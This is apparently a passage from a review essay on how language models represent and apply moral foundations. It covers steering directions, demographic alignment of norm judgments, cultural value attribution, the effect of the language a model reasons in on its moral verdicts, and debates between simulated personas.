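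The researchers started from the vignettes and used a language model to expand them to about 200 for each foundation. They also had a set about breaches of ordinary social norms. They ran each vignette through the model and recorded the numbers that represented it at the last word piece. For each layer of the model, they then calculated

direction for purity = average for purity vignettes − average for other vignettes

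and did the same for the other four foundations.

The researchers applied these directions to comments from the Reddit collection to check that they captured more than the style of the vignettes. In all seven base models, comments that people had labeled with a foundation tended to score higher in that foundation's direction. The AUC was above 0.55 in every case, though this is a low threshold because chance is 0.5. Authority was usually the easiest foundation to detect and loyalty the hardest. Base models have not been trained in how to behave, so they must have learned these distinctions from ordinary text. Later training strengthened some of the distinctions and weakened others, depending on the model family.

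Steering the models along these directions, as described in the previous section, also changed their questionnaire answers. Steering toward a foundation raised its MFQ-2 score, and steering away from it lowered the score. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the change was close to proportional to the strength of the steering. Steering toward the binding foundations also made a model's answer to a question about political ideology more conservative.

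That last result may help explain the odd correlations in GPT-3.5's answers. The newer models evidently contain some of the links between moral and political views found in people, but these links appear only when something shifts the foundation scores, which random variation between repeated runs doesn't do.

The paper also goes too far in taking its results as support for the theory itself, against the view that all morality comes down to harm. The researchers sorted the vignettes into foundations before looking for the directions, and they could probably also have found separate directions for stories set in kitchens, offices and churches. The model's ability to tell purity from care shows that people write about them differently, but both could still matter to people because of harm.

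The results are good evidence that the models have concepts of the foundations and that these concepts affect their ratings, but they do not establish that the models are committed to the foundations. A historian of religion may understand why a certain act would defile a temple without thinking that anything has been defiled. To show that a model is committed to purity, researchers would need to find that it gives purity similar weight in unrelated conversations, keeps doing so when a user argues against it, and acts accordingly when carrying out a task. The steering experiments measured questionnaire ratings, not actions.

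An early experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues shows that a model's questionnaire ratings can fail to match its actions. They searched for prompts that made GPT-3 put the most weight on each foundation in the MFQ, then asked it how much it would donate to Save the Children. It offered 39 percent less with the care prompt than with the loyalty prompt. With only 20 conversations per prompt, the difference may owe a lot to the wording, but if the care prompt had made the model give more weight to suffering beyond the questionnaire, it should not have lowered the donation to a children's charity.

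### Whose norms do models reproduce?

Abdurahman and colleagues report that models' answers resemble people's less as the human sample becomes less Western, educated and rich. The similarity also varies within one country. In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025), Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues used 400 everyday rules of behavior that 100 Americans had already judged, with 50 judging each rule. The participants estimated, on a five-step scale, what share of people would agree with each rule. The researchers gave 11 models the same task and measured how many steps each model's answer was from the most common answer in each demographic group.

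All 11 models were closest to people under 40, people who had never married and people without children. Eight were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000 a year, but the other three, including GPT-4o, were closest to those earning less than $30,000. Group size may affect these matches, because the most common answer in a very small group depends partly on chance. The models also agreed with one another more than the people did, so combining several models would not restore the variety missing from their answers.

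The format of the question could matter more than any of this. On rules drawn from a Reddit confessions forum, the smallest Llama model's answers were 0.77 steps from the typical human answer with a plain prompt, and 2.56 steps away when the prompt also described the answer options.

Models also assign values to people based on their culture. Howard, Su and Fraser (2026), in *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*, showed models pictures of the same person in different surroundings and asked about the person's values. Qwen2.5-VL's answers mentioned care most often when the person was at a Christian church, and put relatively more emphasis on loyalty and purity when the person was at a Hindu temple or a Shinto shrine. Two other models' answers hardly varied.

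Some of these differences might be accurate, so Howard and colleagues checked them against international surveys. In several models, the relationship between social class and respect for authority was the opposite of the one in the surveys. Using personas as survey participants is therefore risky, because a model told to answer as a poor person may give the answers it associates with poverty, which can be the opposite of what poor people say.

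### The language of the question and of the reasoning

The simplest way to test the effect of language is to translate the questionnaire. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) did this with the MFQ-2, giving it to four models 100 times in each of eight languages. But if a model both reads a question and works out its answer in Chinese, any difference from its English answers could come from either step.

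Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, tested the effect of the language a model reads separately from that of the language it reasons in. They collected 847 conflicts from r/AmItheAsshole, adapted 1,048 Chinese moral dilemmas to the same form, with a narrator who might be in the wrong, and translated each set into the other language. Nine models then judged every story four times, once for each combination of the language in which the model read the story and the language in which it wrote out its reasoning.

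The table shows how much the share of narrators judged to be in the wrong changed, on average, when the researchers switched one language and kept the other the same:

| | Reddit conflicts | Chinese dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Switching the language of the reasoning | 7.2 points | 6.9 points |
| Switching the language of the story | 3.5 points | 3.3 points |

On average, the reasoning language therefore had about twice the effect. Nearly all the models were more lenient than people even in English, and they were generally more lenient still in Chinese. The effect of the reasoning language varied widely between models. It shifted Ernie, from the Chinese company Baidu, by more than 20 points and Claude Sonnet 4 by less than 3.

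Counting the individual verdicts that changed gives a different result. Switching the story's language changed about as many verdicts as switching the reasoning language, and for four models it changed more on the Chinese dilemmas. Both results can be true if reasoning in Chinese mostly makes verdicts more lenient, while translating the story changes them in both directions and the changes largely cancel out. The number of changed verdicts is more relevant to someone who asks a chatbot about one family quarrel. Some of those verdicts might also change if the story were merely reworded in English, a comparison worth testing.

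The models' priorities changed less than their verdicts. Li and colleagues estimated how strongly each foundation in a story affected a model's verdict and ranked the foundations by this effect. The rankings correlated 0.88 on average between language conditions, so the models seem to have applied similar priorities with different severity. This conclusion depends on foundation labels that other language models assigned, and those labels were least reliable for purity.

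The cause is uncertain. The models may apply different norms in Chinese, but their Chinese reasoning was also only about a quarter as long as their English reasoning, and shorter reasoning tended to go with lenient verdicts. Telling the models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards reduced the effect without removing it. The study compared only two languages, so it can't show whether the effect is specific to Chinese or would occur with any language other than English. People also judge some dilemmas differently in a foreign language, so the shift isn't necessarily a defect.

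### Debates between simulated people

If models can play people with different values, researchers could have them argue with one another and see which arguments win. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, created 500 personas by randomly combining age, gender, country, social class, politics and personality. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, played these personas and judged 131 everyday dilemmas on which human annotators had been evenly split. When two personas disagreed about who was to blame, they debated for up to five rounds, rating the blame from 1 to 5 after each turn and stopping early if their ratings converged.

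Politics and personality affected the results most. Authoritarian-right personas blamed the narrator most and libertarian-left personas least. Conservative personas gave more weight to loyalty, authority and purity, and liberal ones to care and fairness. Libertarian personas reached agreement in debates more often than authoritarian ones, as did open and agreeable personas compared with their opposites.

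Liu and colleagues note that many of these patterns match psychological research on people. But that research is public, and the models have probably learned from it or from texts that describe the same stereotypes. When a model playing someone "agreeable" gives in, this shows that it has learned what the word means, but not that the argument would have moved an agreeable person. The models also didn't always match the research or one another. The difference in confidence between male and female personas followed the human pattern in GPT-4o but was reversed in two other models.

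Agreement is also a poor measure of persuasion, because a persona can reach it either by persuading the other or by being persuaded. Liu and colleagues found that personas with higher rates of agreement tended to be more easily persuaded. They also measured how often the final agreement matched a persona's original view, which comes closer to measuring who persuaded whom. But even this measure only compares two personas played by the same model, which generates both the argument and the response to it.

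A short persona description doesn't capture how people may distrust a speaker, stop listening, remember a similar quarrel in their own family, or change their minds again a week later. Traits in a real population also aren't combined at random. The debates were all in English, whatever country a persona came from.

Simulated audiences could still be worth some trust if they can predict results that nobody knows yet. Before running a new reframing experiment, researchers could collect the participants' MFQ answers, have a model play each participant, and publish its predictions of how much each message would change their views. If the predictions were accurate for several experiments on different issues, researchers could reasonably use simulated audiences to choose which messages to test on people.
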